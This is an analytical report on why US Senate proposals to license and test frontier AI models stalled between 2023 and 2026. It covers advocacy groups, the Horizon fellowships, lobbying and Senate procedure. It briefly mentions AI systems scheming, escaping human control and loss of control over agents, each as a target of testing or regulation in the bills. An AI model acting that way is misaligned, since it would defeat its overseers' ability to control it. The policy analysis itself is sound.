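Cruz scheduled a committee session on AI before the August recess but cancelled it, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far it should go, though the bill was still the most likely route to a law that year.

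According to Stan, the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Other Republicans wanted more of the work to begin with industry. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, for example, suggested that companies first work out how to regulate themselves, and Congress could then turn some of their rules into law. If companies ran all the tests, officials would depend on the developer for the facts they needed to stop its product.

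Thune told reporters on 14 September that Congress could put guardrails around the most serious threats without harming the country's position in the AI race. But the next day he was unsure whether the bill would "get any traction", and John Barrasso, his deputy, did not expect a vote. Several senators said AI regulation had hardly come up at the Republicans' policy lunch that day. On 29 September Everett and Gold reported that Cruz and Klobuchar agreed there would be no committee action before the election. Cruz said he was frustrated by the delay and that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress.

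The senators stopped without introducing a bill. After the November elections, Cruz told the Associated Press that bipartisan conversations about the following year were under way. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) discusses several proposals on frontier model safety for the next Congress, but not the Thune–Klobuchar–Cruz draft. The proposals it discusses include the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill with a published text. That bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presented "an imminent catastrophic risk". Unlike the Romney bill, it would therefore apply to unreleased models.

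*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new Senate will have 56 members on the Democratic side and 44 Republicans. On 1 December the Democrats re-elected Schumer as their leader, so he will again control the Senate's schedule. His spokeswoman said he was preparing an AI agenda with the incoming committee chairs. Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Commerce Committee, wants independent testing and strong federal standards. Her AI framework would require developers to promptly report serious safety incidents, including the loss of control over an agent.

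John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, has proposed a select committee on AI because he thinks Congress has made too little progress since the original working group. Cruz replied that taking AI away from existing committees "makes no sense", and Ron Wyden, the incoming chair of the Finance Committee, wanted to see the details first. A select committee might spare senators the old argument over which committee has jurisdiction over AI, but unless the Senate let it report bills, it would have the same weakness as Schumer's group.

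If every Democrat supported it, reviving the 2026 draft would require four Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, compared with nine in 2023. Trump is a larger obstacle, because he has repeatedly argued that AI needs little regulation and can veto a bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. With full attendance, that would require 11 Republican senators and, based on the Democrats' count of at least 259 seats, up to 31 House Republicans.

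## What AI safety advocates did, and how much it mattered

AI safety advocates sent senators evidence and recommendations, drafted legislative text, and publicly endorsed the Romney bill. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, also paid for a programme that placed staff in Senate offices, and that programme caused most of the controversy. These activities are fairly easy to document, but it is much harder to show that they changed what the senators wrote.

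### Statements and memoranda

Advocates had a list of policies ready before the first hearing. The Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking In The Pause* (2023) came out on 12 April, three weeks after the institute's letter demanding a pause. Its recommendations included outside audits, regulation of access to computing power, national AI agencies, liability for harm and measures to stop models from leaking. On 15 May, the day before Altman testified, the institute wrote a memorandum, which Blumenthal later put into the hearing record. It takes up three pages there, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's contents list.

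The institute's executive director asked for more on the day of the July hearing. In *US Senate Hearing ‘Oversight of AI’*, Aguirre (2023) wanted the government to be able to immediately halt work on any system more powerful than GPT-4. Developers would have to prove a powerful system "safe, secure, and ethical" to get a licence to release it.

In October the institute's president, Max Tegmark, attended Schumer's Insight Forum on innovation. Tegmark (2023) argued in *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum* that weak oversight can hurt an industry more than strict oversight. His example was the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, after which, by his account, the government authorised no new plant for over 30 years. This was a shrewd argument to make to Schumer, but Three Mile Island already had a federal licence, so the example supports competent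 inspection more than licensing. Tegmark also wanted auditors to consider the danger of publishing a model's weights, and he would have allowed a licence to restrict publication.

Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, was one of the 17 guests at the December forum on catastrophic risk. In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (Bourgon, 2023), he expected developers to soon build AI that would outperform people at most mental tasks. He expected AI to keep improving past the human level, because machines usually overtake people quickly after scientists automate a task, as they did in chess. He wrote that nobody could reliably direct such a system's goals, because developers grow their models from data and do not understand how they work inside. If companies built such a system before solving that problem, he thought the most likely outcome was human extinction.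 He added that the AI of 2023 posed no such threat.

The comparison with chess is the weakest step in the argument. A chess program can play itself millions of times and get a clear result each time, but no system can practise "strategizing about how to gain power in the larger world" in that way. But Bourgon's short-term proposals do not depend on the comparison. He wanted an office that could license frontier development. In the meantime, companies would test their models for dangerous capabilities and report the results to the AI Safety Institute, which could stop development in a national security emergency. Congress would also create a register of advanced chips, listing each chip's location, owner and use. In the longer term, Bourgon wanted a coalition of countries that would not build smarter-than-human AI, or let anyone else build it, until scientists agreed that it was safe.

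The senators also heard very different advice. The other guests included Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO, a federation of trade unions, and Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (Axios, 2023). Janet Haven, who runs the research institute Data & Society, told the forum that the best way to address theoretical future risks was to address the harm AI was already doing (Data & Society, 2023). Bourgon said there was "a general acknowledgment" that existing systems presented problems too, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*.

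Advocates also tried to change S.3312, the Thune–Klobuchar bill on particular uses of AI. In a May 2024 memo, the Future of Life Institute (2024) recommended adding advanced general-purpose models to the bill's "critical-impact" systems and having outside experts assess whether companies met the standards. It also wanted the commerce secretary to be able to block a system's public release if the risk was unacceptable. These changes would have brought the bill close to the Romney framework. The senators who negotiated a revision in 2026 considered a power to block unsafe models, but that year's cyberattacks are a more likely reason than the memo.

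### Legislative text

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) lobbied Congress directly for mandatory safety rules. Four volunteers without political experience started it in June 2023. In April 2024, the same month as the Romney framework, CAIP published a complete model law, the Responsible AI Act. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, considered it the group's most important document because it gave legislators specific clauses to argue about.

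CAIP revised the text in April 2025 to appeal more to Republicans. Under the revised version, private auditors would have examined every frontier model, and a small government office would have checked their work and could have blocked a release if an audit was inadequate. Large data centres would have had to know their customers, and the government would have had emergency powers to act against a system that was causing a catastrophe or escaping human control. Much of this resembles S.5616, but the senators had introduced that bill four months earlier, so CAIP could just as easily have learned from them as influenced them.

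Green-Lowe also claimed a more direct contribution, saying that in three cases congressional offices accepted CAIP's edits to their draft bills. The edits gave a safety office more power, for example, or protected its officials' financial independence. He would not name the congressional offices, because doing so would break Washington's rules of confidentiality, and said only that they belonged to relatively senior members. None of the three bills passed. His claim is plausible, since congressional staff often take suggestions from outside groups, but outsiders cannot check it or tell whether the edits had any connection to the Safety Review Office in S.5616.

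### Endorsing the Romney bill

CAIP and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a larger advocacy group that also works on present harms, both praised S.5616 when the senators introduced it in December 2024, but they described it differently. MacKenzie wrote for ARI, in *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, that the bill would guard against the "misuse and misalignment" of frontier models.

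The bill's text fits the term "misuse" much better than "misalignment". Its evaluations covered only five listed risks, so a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its makers did not intend) would have passed unless its behaviour increased one of those risks. MIRI had asked the senators in May to close this gap, without success. MacKenzie's subheading, which lists only biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats, was closer to the text.

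Green-Lowe described the bill more accurately in the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024), as protection against misuse in weapons of mass destruction and automated cyberattacks. He got some details wrong. For example, he wrote that the office would have a team of 50 technical experts, but 50 was only the limit on hiring outside the normal civil service rules. In May 2025 he complained that the senators had made no provision for misaligned AI.

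An endorsement can help a bill because congressional staff want to know who supports it before they commit their own office. These two endorsements came too late to help. CAIP published its statement the day after the bill was introduced, with two weeks left in that Congress, and Green-Lowe acknowledged that the bill could not pass. He hoped it would be a blueprint for 2025.

### The Horizon fellowships

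In October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, provided most of Open Philanthropy's money. The fellows were placed by a non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Politico said Open Philanthropy had effectively created Horizon in 2022, when it set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy, Horizon aimed to help government keep up with new technology through placements of one or two years.

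Politico reported that Heinrich, Rounds and Young, three of the four members of the Senate AI working group, each had a fellow in their office working on AI or biosecurity. A fourth fellow, in Blumenthal's office, had come directly from OpenAI. The Senate Commerce Committee also had a fellow, whom it later hired full-time. Politico did not list Hawley, Romney, Reed, Moran or King as having fellows.

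The main allegation was that the fellows belonged to a network that was turning Washington's attention from existing harms to speculative ones, and that the resulting rules might benefit companies with links to Open Philanthropy. The links were real:

- Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017.
- Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and an Open Philanthropy official sat on its board.
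- Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, considered it a conflict of interest for fellows to work on subjects in which their funders had specific policy interests. David Skaggs, a former board chair of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought the arrangement looked like an attempt to hide where the fellows came from.

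Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that it had played no active role in choosing, training or placing the fellows. He said it was misguided to think that money motivated its work, and Moskovitz promised to give any profit from Anthropic to charity. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme did not pursue particular policies, test applicants' beliefs about long-term risk or direct fellows to particular offices. He would not say how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. According to a 2022 document that Politico had found, the fellowship would consider candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophic risks, but people with other views were also welcome.

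The Senate offices mostly played down the fellows' role. Young's spokesman said his fellow worked on biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy. Heinrich's spokesman said senior staff supervised his fellow. Blumenthal's spokesman said the senator made his own decisions, but would not say whether the fellow was helping with the licensing plan.

Non-profits may legally pay such salaries, and other organisations run similar schemes. Lazzaro (2023), summarising the article for Fortune, wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence". That is too strong, since Politico had found several of the placements on Horizon's own website. But the offices could have been more open. Open Philanthropy said the job included researching policy and educating members of Congress, and a senator who accepts that kind of help should be willing to tell the public which subjects the fellow works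 on.

The Senate's later record is a rough test, but it counts heavily against the idea that placing a Horizon fellow in an office was enough to determine its policy. The working group's roadmap of May 2024 asked for more study and proposed no licence, although three of the group's four members had a fellow. If the fellows had steered their offices towards catastrophic risk, the group should have produced a strong plan. The senators who concentrated on extreme risks were Romney's group, and Politico had connected none of them with Horizon. This does not rule out smaller effects, and some of the roadmap's requests, such as the one for an estimate of the danger from artificial general intelligence, may have come from a fellow.

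### Where the senators' ideas came from

Politico reported that Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, had written a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI. In an email of 19 April 2023, Alstott claimed to have shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, and he asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. A RAND spokesman confirmed the email and said the document was not final.

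Altman proposed licensing to Blumenthal's subcommittee four weeks later. The idea was evidently already circulating in Congress before his hearing made it famous. Nobody has published the names of the 40 staffers, so the proposal cannot be traced to Blumenthal, Hawley or Romney.

Alstott's effect on Romney is easier to see. He testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023, and Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Seven months later, Romney and his colleagues cited Alstott's testimony in their letter to the working group. This is the best evidence that someone connected to the advocates influenced one of the proposals. It shows that Alstott strengthened Romney's concern, but not that he persuaded Romney to choose a licence.

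It is also unclear whether to count Alstott as an advocate. Politico called him a well-known effective altruist, part of a movement whose followers try to do as much good as possible and often prioritize catastrophic risks. RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that spring for research on AI and biosecurity. But Alstott had also worked in the Biden White House, and RAND has advised the government on national security for decades. RAND said its funders could not influence its analysis.

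The example of CSET, the Georgetown research centre, supports RAND on this point. Open Philanthropy had given CSET $97 million by 2021 and was still its largest donor, but CSET criticised the licensing plan in the Blumenthal–Hawley framework. A donor can determine which subjects a think tank studies without determining its conclusions.

For most ideas, advocates were one of several possible sources:

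| Idea | Advocates' version | Senators' version | Another likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A licence before release | Aguirre, July 2023 | Both frameworks | Altman's testimony, May 2023 |
| A threshold of 10^26 operations | Regulation of computing power, without that number, April 2023 | Romney framework and bill | Biden's executive order, October 2023 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Bourgon, December 2023 | Romney bill | Altman, May 2023, and Amodei, July 2023 |
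| Licences that limit publication of weights | Tegmark, October 2023 | Romney framework | Testimony by Amodei and Bengio, July 2023 |
| No Section 230 protection for AI | Tegmark, October 2023 | S.1993, June 2023, and the Blumenthal–Hawley framework | Hawley's own remarks, May 2023 |

The compute threshold is the easiest proposal to trace, because Romney's group took the number directly from the executive order. Biden had used it to decide which developers must report to the government, and a Lawfare article noted that no existing model had used that much computing power. Advocates may have influenced the order, but if so, their influence reached the senators through the White House. On Section 230, the senators acted first and the advocates agreed with them.

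The table cannot separate the advocates' influence from that of companies or officials who wanted the same thing. Altman's proposal for an agency, for example, was popular without their help. The law firm Pillsbury counted Durbin, Graham, Welch and Booker as supporters of a federal AI agency at the May hearing alone. A better test is what happened to the proposals that mainly the advocates wanted. In 2024 they asked for compulsory tests for loss of control, outside audits, and a threshold that officials could lower quickly. The Romney bill contained none of these, and its sponsors also dropped the licence that had been in their framework. The advocates were apparently most successful when someone more powerful agreed with them.

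S.2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill of 2025, is a partial exception. Its testing programme would test for loss of control and for "scheming", a term AI safety researchers used long before senators did. Hawley and Blumenthal had heard Bengio and Russell describe these dangers in 2023, and leading AI companies had since started testing for some of them, so the idea could have reached the bill by several routes. All of these routes began with researchers who worried about losing control of AI, so the bill is stronger evidence of their long-term influence than anything in the proposals of 2023 and 2024.

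### What the advocates disagreed about

AI safety advocates made conflicting recommendations, so senators could not have followed them all. In *Taking control*, written for the campaign group Control AI, Miotti (2023) argued that voluntary commitments by companies were inadequate and proposed a worldwide limit on the computing power used to train any AI system. Bourgon wanted a similar international halt but offered Congress smaller steps towards it. CAIP did not ask for a halt. Green-Lowe said that congressional staff stared blankly and soon ended the meeting when he mentioned a ban or pause on superintelligence research, but invited him back when he talked about compulsory audits.

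Advocates also disagreed about liability. Tegmark wanted developers of advanced general-purpose models to be liable for the harm they caused. CAIP's model law would have let private groups sue only after an AI disaster that had cost them at least $1 billion. That threshold might have suited the catastrophes CAIP worried about, but it would have been useless to the parents whom Hawley wanted to let sue. Hawley's natural allies on liability were therefore advocates who shared Tegmark's position rather than CAIP's.

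According to Green-Lowe, ARI concentrated on more moderate measures, such as funding for voluntary standards, and left CAIP to demand binding rules. This probably helped ARI gain access to more offices, but it left very few people in Washington arguing openly for the strongest measures.

### The end of the Center for AI Policy

CAIP was tiny for a group trying to change federal law, averaging about six full-time staff and never having more than ten. In 2025 it had two lobbyists to cover all 535 members of Congress. Green-Lowe put its minimum budget at $1.6 million a year, which by his figures was about a fifteenth of what Meta spent on lobbying in 2024. In less than two years, CAIP held 406 meetings with congressional offices and endorsed about a dozen bills. One was the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have put $5 million toward ways for sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers.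 CAIP was the only group listed as endorsing it, which baffled Green-Lowe.

In May 2025 Green-Lowe announced that CAIP had about $150,000 left, roughly one month's costs. The year before, donors had written six-figure cheques after a half-hour call, but Open Philanthropy, MIRI and at least six other funders had since turned him down. He said none of them had offered a specific criticism. Some preferred other projects, some no longer believed that politics was an effective way to make AI safer, and some had heard from third parties that CAIP was a poor investment. Green-Lowe thought they were wrong, and that donors in general spent too much on research and too little on persuading legislators.

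A former employee later gave a less flattering account, saying that CAIP had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that did not suit them and lacked technical expertise. Its staff disagreed about strategy, and two of the founding team left early. The former employee supported Green-Lowe's wider complaint, guessing that only about $20 million of the roughly $800 million spent each year on AI safety went to direct advocacy. The estimate was very rough, partly because funders do not publish all their grants. The former employee also said that nobody really knew what CAIP had achieved.

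The appeal did not raise enough. *AI Policy Weekly #77*, from the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), records that in the group's last normal week a staff member finished estimating what the model law would cost the government and companies. In June 2025 CAIP stopped most of its work and laid off most of its staff, keeping a small reserve to review important federal bills in confidence. It said that restarting would take about $150,000 a month for at least six months. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S.2938 three months after CAIP closed, so the group that had asked most openly for such a bill was no longer there to lobby for it.

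### Too much influence, or too little

Critics thought the advocates had too much influence. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that concern about extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and privacy, and that licensing would entrench the leading companies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, who had helped write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, feared that Congress would focus on AI only once before moving on. If so, time spent on future dangers would leave less for present ones. Civil rights groups were organising too, and Booker attended their briefing in September 2023, but Raji considered them badly outmatched in money and coordination.

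Attention to extreme risks did not displace present harms in the Senate, though critics had reason to worry in October 2023 that it would. Present harms accounted for most of the May hearing and much of the Blumenthal–Hawley framework. The Commerce Committee took up neither oversight proposal, and the one AI bill from its July 2024 session that became law, the Take It Down Act, dealt with a present harm. Congress did little about bias or privacy, but it did no more about extreme risks.

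Raji's argument about the companies is better. Levine gave much the same answer as Altman had in May 2023, that rules for frontier models would burden the leading companies and spare smaller ones. That does not help a company trying to catch up. The companies' own behaviour does not fully support either side. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed licensing in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners", and by 2025 Altman was warning against government approval before release. If advocates were trying to help the leading companies, those companies did not want the help for long. Licensing could still have protected them from competitors, whatever anyone intended.

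Others in the movement thought advocates had been too timid or too few. Green-Lowe believed they had wasted their best opportunity in the spring of 2023, when Congress was alarmed but advocates had neither a concrete policy nor a network to promote one. He was a little unfair about the policy, since the Future of Life Institute had published its list in April and Alstott had a detailed plan, but neither was a bill a senator could introduce. CAIP's model law came out 11 months after Altman's hearing.

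This also explains how advocates could look powerful to Politico and weak to Green-Lowe. Open Philanthropy funded think tanks, research and fellowships, which gave people worried about catastrophic risk a presence across Washington. It gave ARI a substantial grant but refused to fund CAIP in 2025. Think tank experts can tell a senator why a danger matters, as Alstott did with Romney. Someone else then has to draft the bill, find co-sponsors and keep asking a committee chair for a markup, and very few advocates had that job.

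## Why the proposals did not advance

No Senate committee voted on either oversight proposal in 2023 or 2024. S.3312, the Thune–Klobuchar bill on particular uses of AI, passed its committee but never reached a vote in the full Senate, even though it was milder than either proposal and had a complete legal text 13 months before the Romney bill.

| | Blumenthal–Hawley framework, September 2023 | Romney framework, April 2024 | Romney bill (S.5616), December 2024 | S.3312, as introduced in November 2023 |
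|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | General-purpose models such as GPT-4; models for high-risk uses | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations that are general-purpose or meant for a few dangerous fields | Much the same, if Americans can use them | AI for listed uses, whatever its size; generative AI on large platforms |
| Responsible body | An independent body, not further described | One of four options | A new office in the Commerce Department | The Commerce Department |
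| Strongest power | Refuse a licence | Refuse a licence or limit how widely a model spreads | Forbid a release | Stop deployment after a deliberate breach |
| Liability | Private right of action; no Section 230 protection | No new right to sue | No new right to sue | No new right to sue |
| Penalties | Unstated | Unstated | Up to 10 years in prison; up to $1 million a day | Up to $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction |
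| Stage reached | Outline only | Outline, later turned into S.5616 | Introduced and sent to committee | Approved by committee |

Most bills introduced in the 118th Congress failed. Senators introduced more than 5,600, and only 274 measures from the two chambers became law. Even if all 274 had started in the Senate, fewer than 5 percent of Senate bills would have succeeded. Anyone who blames one senator or one company for the failure of the AI proposals therefore has to show that the proposals would otherwise have passed.

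### Timing

Blumenthal and Hawley's framework did not get a vote because it had no bill text for a committee to mark up. CSET noted news reports that a bill would follow, but the senators did not introduce one in that Congress. It is unclear why, since both wanted legislation by the end of 2023. The version from Senator Blumenthal's office repeatedly states what Congress "should" do but leaves the difficult choices open, such as which test results would justify refusing a licence. The sponsors also preferred different remedies, with Hawley trusting courts and Blumenthal wanting an enforcer. They may have found these questions too hard to settle, but there is no direct evidence of this.

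The Romney group ran out of time to advance its bill. It stopped taking comments on its framework on 17 May 2024 and introduced the bill 216 days later, with 15 days of the Congress left. AIP's *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* lists the introduction as the bill's only action. The bill lost its main sponsor when Romney retired, but Reed, Moran, King and Hassan stayed in the Senate and could have reintroduced it in January.

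Romney's bill might have reached the Commerce Committee's session of 31 July 2024 if he had introduced it earlier, but S.3312 did reach that session and gained little from it. According to Bill Sponsor's *Artificial Intelligence Research Innovation and Accountability Act of 2023*, the committee approved S.3312 that day, but Cantwell did not formally report it to the Senate until 18 December, 140 days later and one day before Romney introduced his bill.

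Lateness made it practically impossible for the Romney bill to pass in December 2024, but it cannot fully explain why the proposals failed, because other bills had plenty of time. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S.1993, on Section 230, with more than 18 months left in the Congress. Their bill on testing frontier models, S.2938, had a full text from September 2025, and they were still asking for a vote a year later.

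### The route through the Senate

In the April 2024 letter, published by Senator Reed's office (2024), Romney's group asked the Senate AI working group to help create "a framework that can become law". The working group could not report a bill, and a month later its roadmap left the legislation to the committees. The Future of Life Institute warned that this deference could delay a law until it was too late to be effective. The institute was disappointed because it wanted licensing, but it was right about the delay.

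The committees had their own priorities. The Romney bill went to the Commerce Committee, where only one of its five sponsors, Moran, had a seat. S.3312, the *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024), had eight sponsors, four from each party, all of whom sat on that committee. Cantwell, the committee's chair, had a bill of her own. A chair with time for only a few AI bills in a session has good reason to choose her own and those of her committee colleagues.

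S.1993 and S.2938 also went to Commerce, even though S.2938 would have placed its testing programme in the Department of Energy. Hawley and Blumenthal, who held the best-known hearings on AI, sat on Judiciary and therefore had no vote in the committee that controlled their bills.

This evidence is circumstantial, and nobody has shown that Cantwell kept the Romney proposal off the agenda to protect her own bill. Committee leaders do protect their jurisdiction, though. Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming House committee leaders lobbied against a select panel on AI in November 2026 for this reason.

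During the Thune–Klobuchar–Cruz talks of 2026, Thune was majority leader and Cruz chaired the Commerce Committee, so the negotiators controlled both the markup and the floor, but they still did not introduce a bill. A poor procedural route probably kept the earlier proposals from getting a committee hearing, but a good one would not have been enough to pass them.

### Opponents in the Senate

Cruz's opposition is the easiest to document. In December 2023 he blocked S.1993 on the Senate floor, partly because no committee had considered it. On 29 September 2026 he objected when Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked for unanimous consent to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) cites Warner's office for the objection. Two other Warner bills, one on health care cybersecurity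 and one on customer service at the tax agency, passed the Senate.

Warner's co-sponsors were Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. All three are Democrats, so the request was unlikely to succeed in a Republican Senate.

An objection to unanimous consent shows only that one senator is opposed. The majority leader can respond by moving for cloture and spending several days on the bill. Schumer did not do this for S.1993, nor did Thune for Warner's bill. Their inaction mattered at least as much as Cruz's objection, because a leader who strongly supported either bill would have sought a vote despite one senator's opposition.

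Cruz also had much less power over the two frameworks than his reputation suggests. Democrats ran the Commerce Committee in 2023 and 2024, so he could not have blocked a markup of the Romney proposal. He did not oppose every rule for frontier models either, since he helped negotiate the 2026 draft.

### Companies and investors

IBM was the clearest corporate opponent of licensing. Roll Call reported that IBM and its subsidiaries spent $5.6 million on lobbying Congress in 2023. As many as 100 of its executives travelled to Washington in June 2024 to discuss AI legislation. IBM had a commercial reason to defend open models. It compared their development to that of Linux, the open-source operating system that runs on its mainframes.

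Meta spent more on lobbying than IBM. Its 2024 total was about $24 million, according to Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy. Meta published the weights of its Llama models, and the overseer proposed in the Romney framework could have refused to allow their publication. Neither company's total shows how much it spent opposing oversight of frontier models, because IBM's covers many subjects besides AI and Meta also lobbied on privacy and children's safety.

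Lobbying disclosure forms would not settle whether companies opposed the proposals. American lobbyists must name the bills they work on where practicable, but they do not have to state which side they took. The two frameworks had no bill numbers, and S.5616 was pending for only 15 days. A company could therefore have spent months arguing against licences in Senate offices with very little of that work appearing in its disclosures.

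Investors in AI companies opposed strict rules too. In December 2023, Ben Horowitz of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced that the firm would support candidates who shared its optimism about technology and oppose those who wanted to hold it back. In August 2025, the firm helped start Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million. The fund came too late to affect the 2023 and 2024 proposals, but it may have discouraged some members of Congress afterwards.

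The proposals' failure is hard to blame on the industry, mainly because the industry was divided in 2023. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for licences in May, and in September Microsoft's Brad Smith called them indispensable in some cases. Their support did not produce a bill. OpenAI had turned against prior approval by 2025, but both proposals had already failed.

The variety of proposed remedies may have helped opponents more than money did. IBM preferred lawsuits to licences, and Hawley also wanted lawsuits. But when he tried to remove a legal protection from AI companies, Cruz objected, and civil liberties groups joined the industry in opposing the bill. Senators who supported accountability in general could therefore find a respectable reason to reject each proposal.

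Even a bill that did not require a licence could provoke opponents of licensing. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) described S.2938 as forbidding deployment until a model met safety criteria, but the text required developers to supply information and take part in tests, not to pass them. Hawley and Blumenthal thus risked this opposition with a bill that would not have let the government refuse a release.

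### The voluntary commitments and Executive Order 14110

Senators who were unsure about a law could also reason that the White House was already acting. On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the White House that they would test their models before release, share information about risks and protect unreleased model weights. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, joined on 12 September, the same day Nvidia's chief scientist testified to Blumenthal's subcommittee.

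President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October. The Romney letter describes the order's main rules for frontier AI. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them, and cloud companies had to report the biggest training runs by foreign customers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would write guidance for evaluating biological and cyber harms, and the Department of Energy would develop tests for these and other dangers.

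Biden's executive order gave officials information but no power to stop a release. The Romney group used it as a starting point and asked Congress for "a permanent framework", since a later president could revoke an executive order in a day. The administration also wanted legislation and, according to WFTV, called on lawmakers to develop policies after the order. Less committed senators may still have found the order a convenient reason to wait.

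Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025. If the order had been the main obstacle to legislation, revoking it should have helped bills advance. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S.2938 eight months later, with the same compute threshold, but it did not advance. This evidence is limited because Republicans also took control of the Senate in January 2025.

Biden's order may have hurt the Romney proposal in a different way. In July 2024 the Republican platform promised to repeal the order, so a Republican who joined Romney after that would have been supporting a threshold that the party's candidate planned to abolish. The sponsors may have noticed this problem, since the findings in the December 2024 Senate bill repeat much of the April letter but leave out its two paragraphs on the order.

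Something similar happened in 2026. On 29 September the heads of six leading technology companies signed an accord with Trump that relied largely on voluntary measures, such as internal and external auditors. Everett and Gold had already reported at 4:43 that morning that the Senate talks were at a standstill, so the signing itself does not explain their collapse. The evidence shows only that the negotiators may have known an accord was coming.

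### The election, China and the voters

The election year made a law harder to pass, but Congress could still pass a severe technology law when legislators agreed on the danger and could attach the measure to another bill. Romney blamed the Senate's slowness, "particularly in an election year", and IBM's Chris Padilla also doubted that a law would pass in 2024. An election leaves less time to legislate and makes each party less willing to give the other a success. Yet on 24 April 2024, eight days after the Romney letter, Biden signed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States. Congress had attached it to a foreign aid package.

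Fear of China helped senators restrict a Chinese company through the TikTok law, but it also gave them an argument against restricting American companies. The Romney group anticipated this argument. In its letter, the group insisted that the American industry keep its advantage over foreign adversaries, and the sponsors named their bill the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act.

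Senators were still making the argument at Hawley's hearing in September 2026. "What we don't want to do is fall behind China," said Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, according to MeriTalk. Rick Scott of Florida repeatedly made the same point. In the following weeks, House leaders of both parties supported adding limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill. Export controls were one of the five parts of the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, and the one that required the least of American AI developers.

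Senators faced little pressure from voters to act quickly on AI in 2024. The main national exit poll asked voters to choose among five issues, and AI was not one of them. In November 2026, by contrast, one exit poll found that 56 percent of voters considered AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring.

The change is large, but the question combined two subjects. Someone angry about a data centre's effect on electricity bills may have no opinion on biological tests for AI models. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres, and the Senate responded to that concern first. On 9 November it voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change federal permitting and protect customers from some of the costs of data centres. The leadership could evidently find floor time for a bill with enough support in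 the weeks after an election.

### The vote of July 2025

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a large budget bill. The version approved by the House would have stopped states from enforcing many of their AI laws for ten years, and would not have replaced them with federal rules. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, led the effort to remove the moratorium.

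Senators agreed less than the near-unanimous vote to remove the moratorium suggests. Cruz had championed the moratorium but voted to remove it after a compromise with Blackburn collapsed. Thom Tillis cast the only vote to keep it. Other senators objected to it for different reasons, including states' rights, the protection of artists and children, and the lack of any national standard.

Senators can reject a clause for different reasons, but at least 60 of them must accept the same agency, threshold and penalties to pass a licensing law. The vote is therefore weak evidence of how many would have supported either framework. It does show that the industry could not remove state laws without offering something in return, which gave supporters of federal rules bargaining power.

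Lawmakers have not agreed on the terms of a federal law. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has been rewriting the FRONTIER Act, the House bill on advanced models, so that it overrides only weaker state laws. Lau and colleagues cite a report that Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who wrote the original bill with her, had not accepted the changes by the end of November 2026, and that she might go ahead without him.

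### Pressure and resistance in 2026

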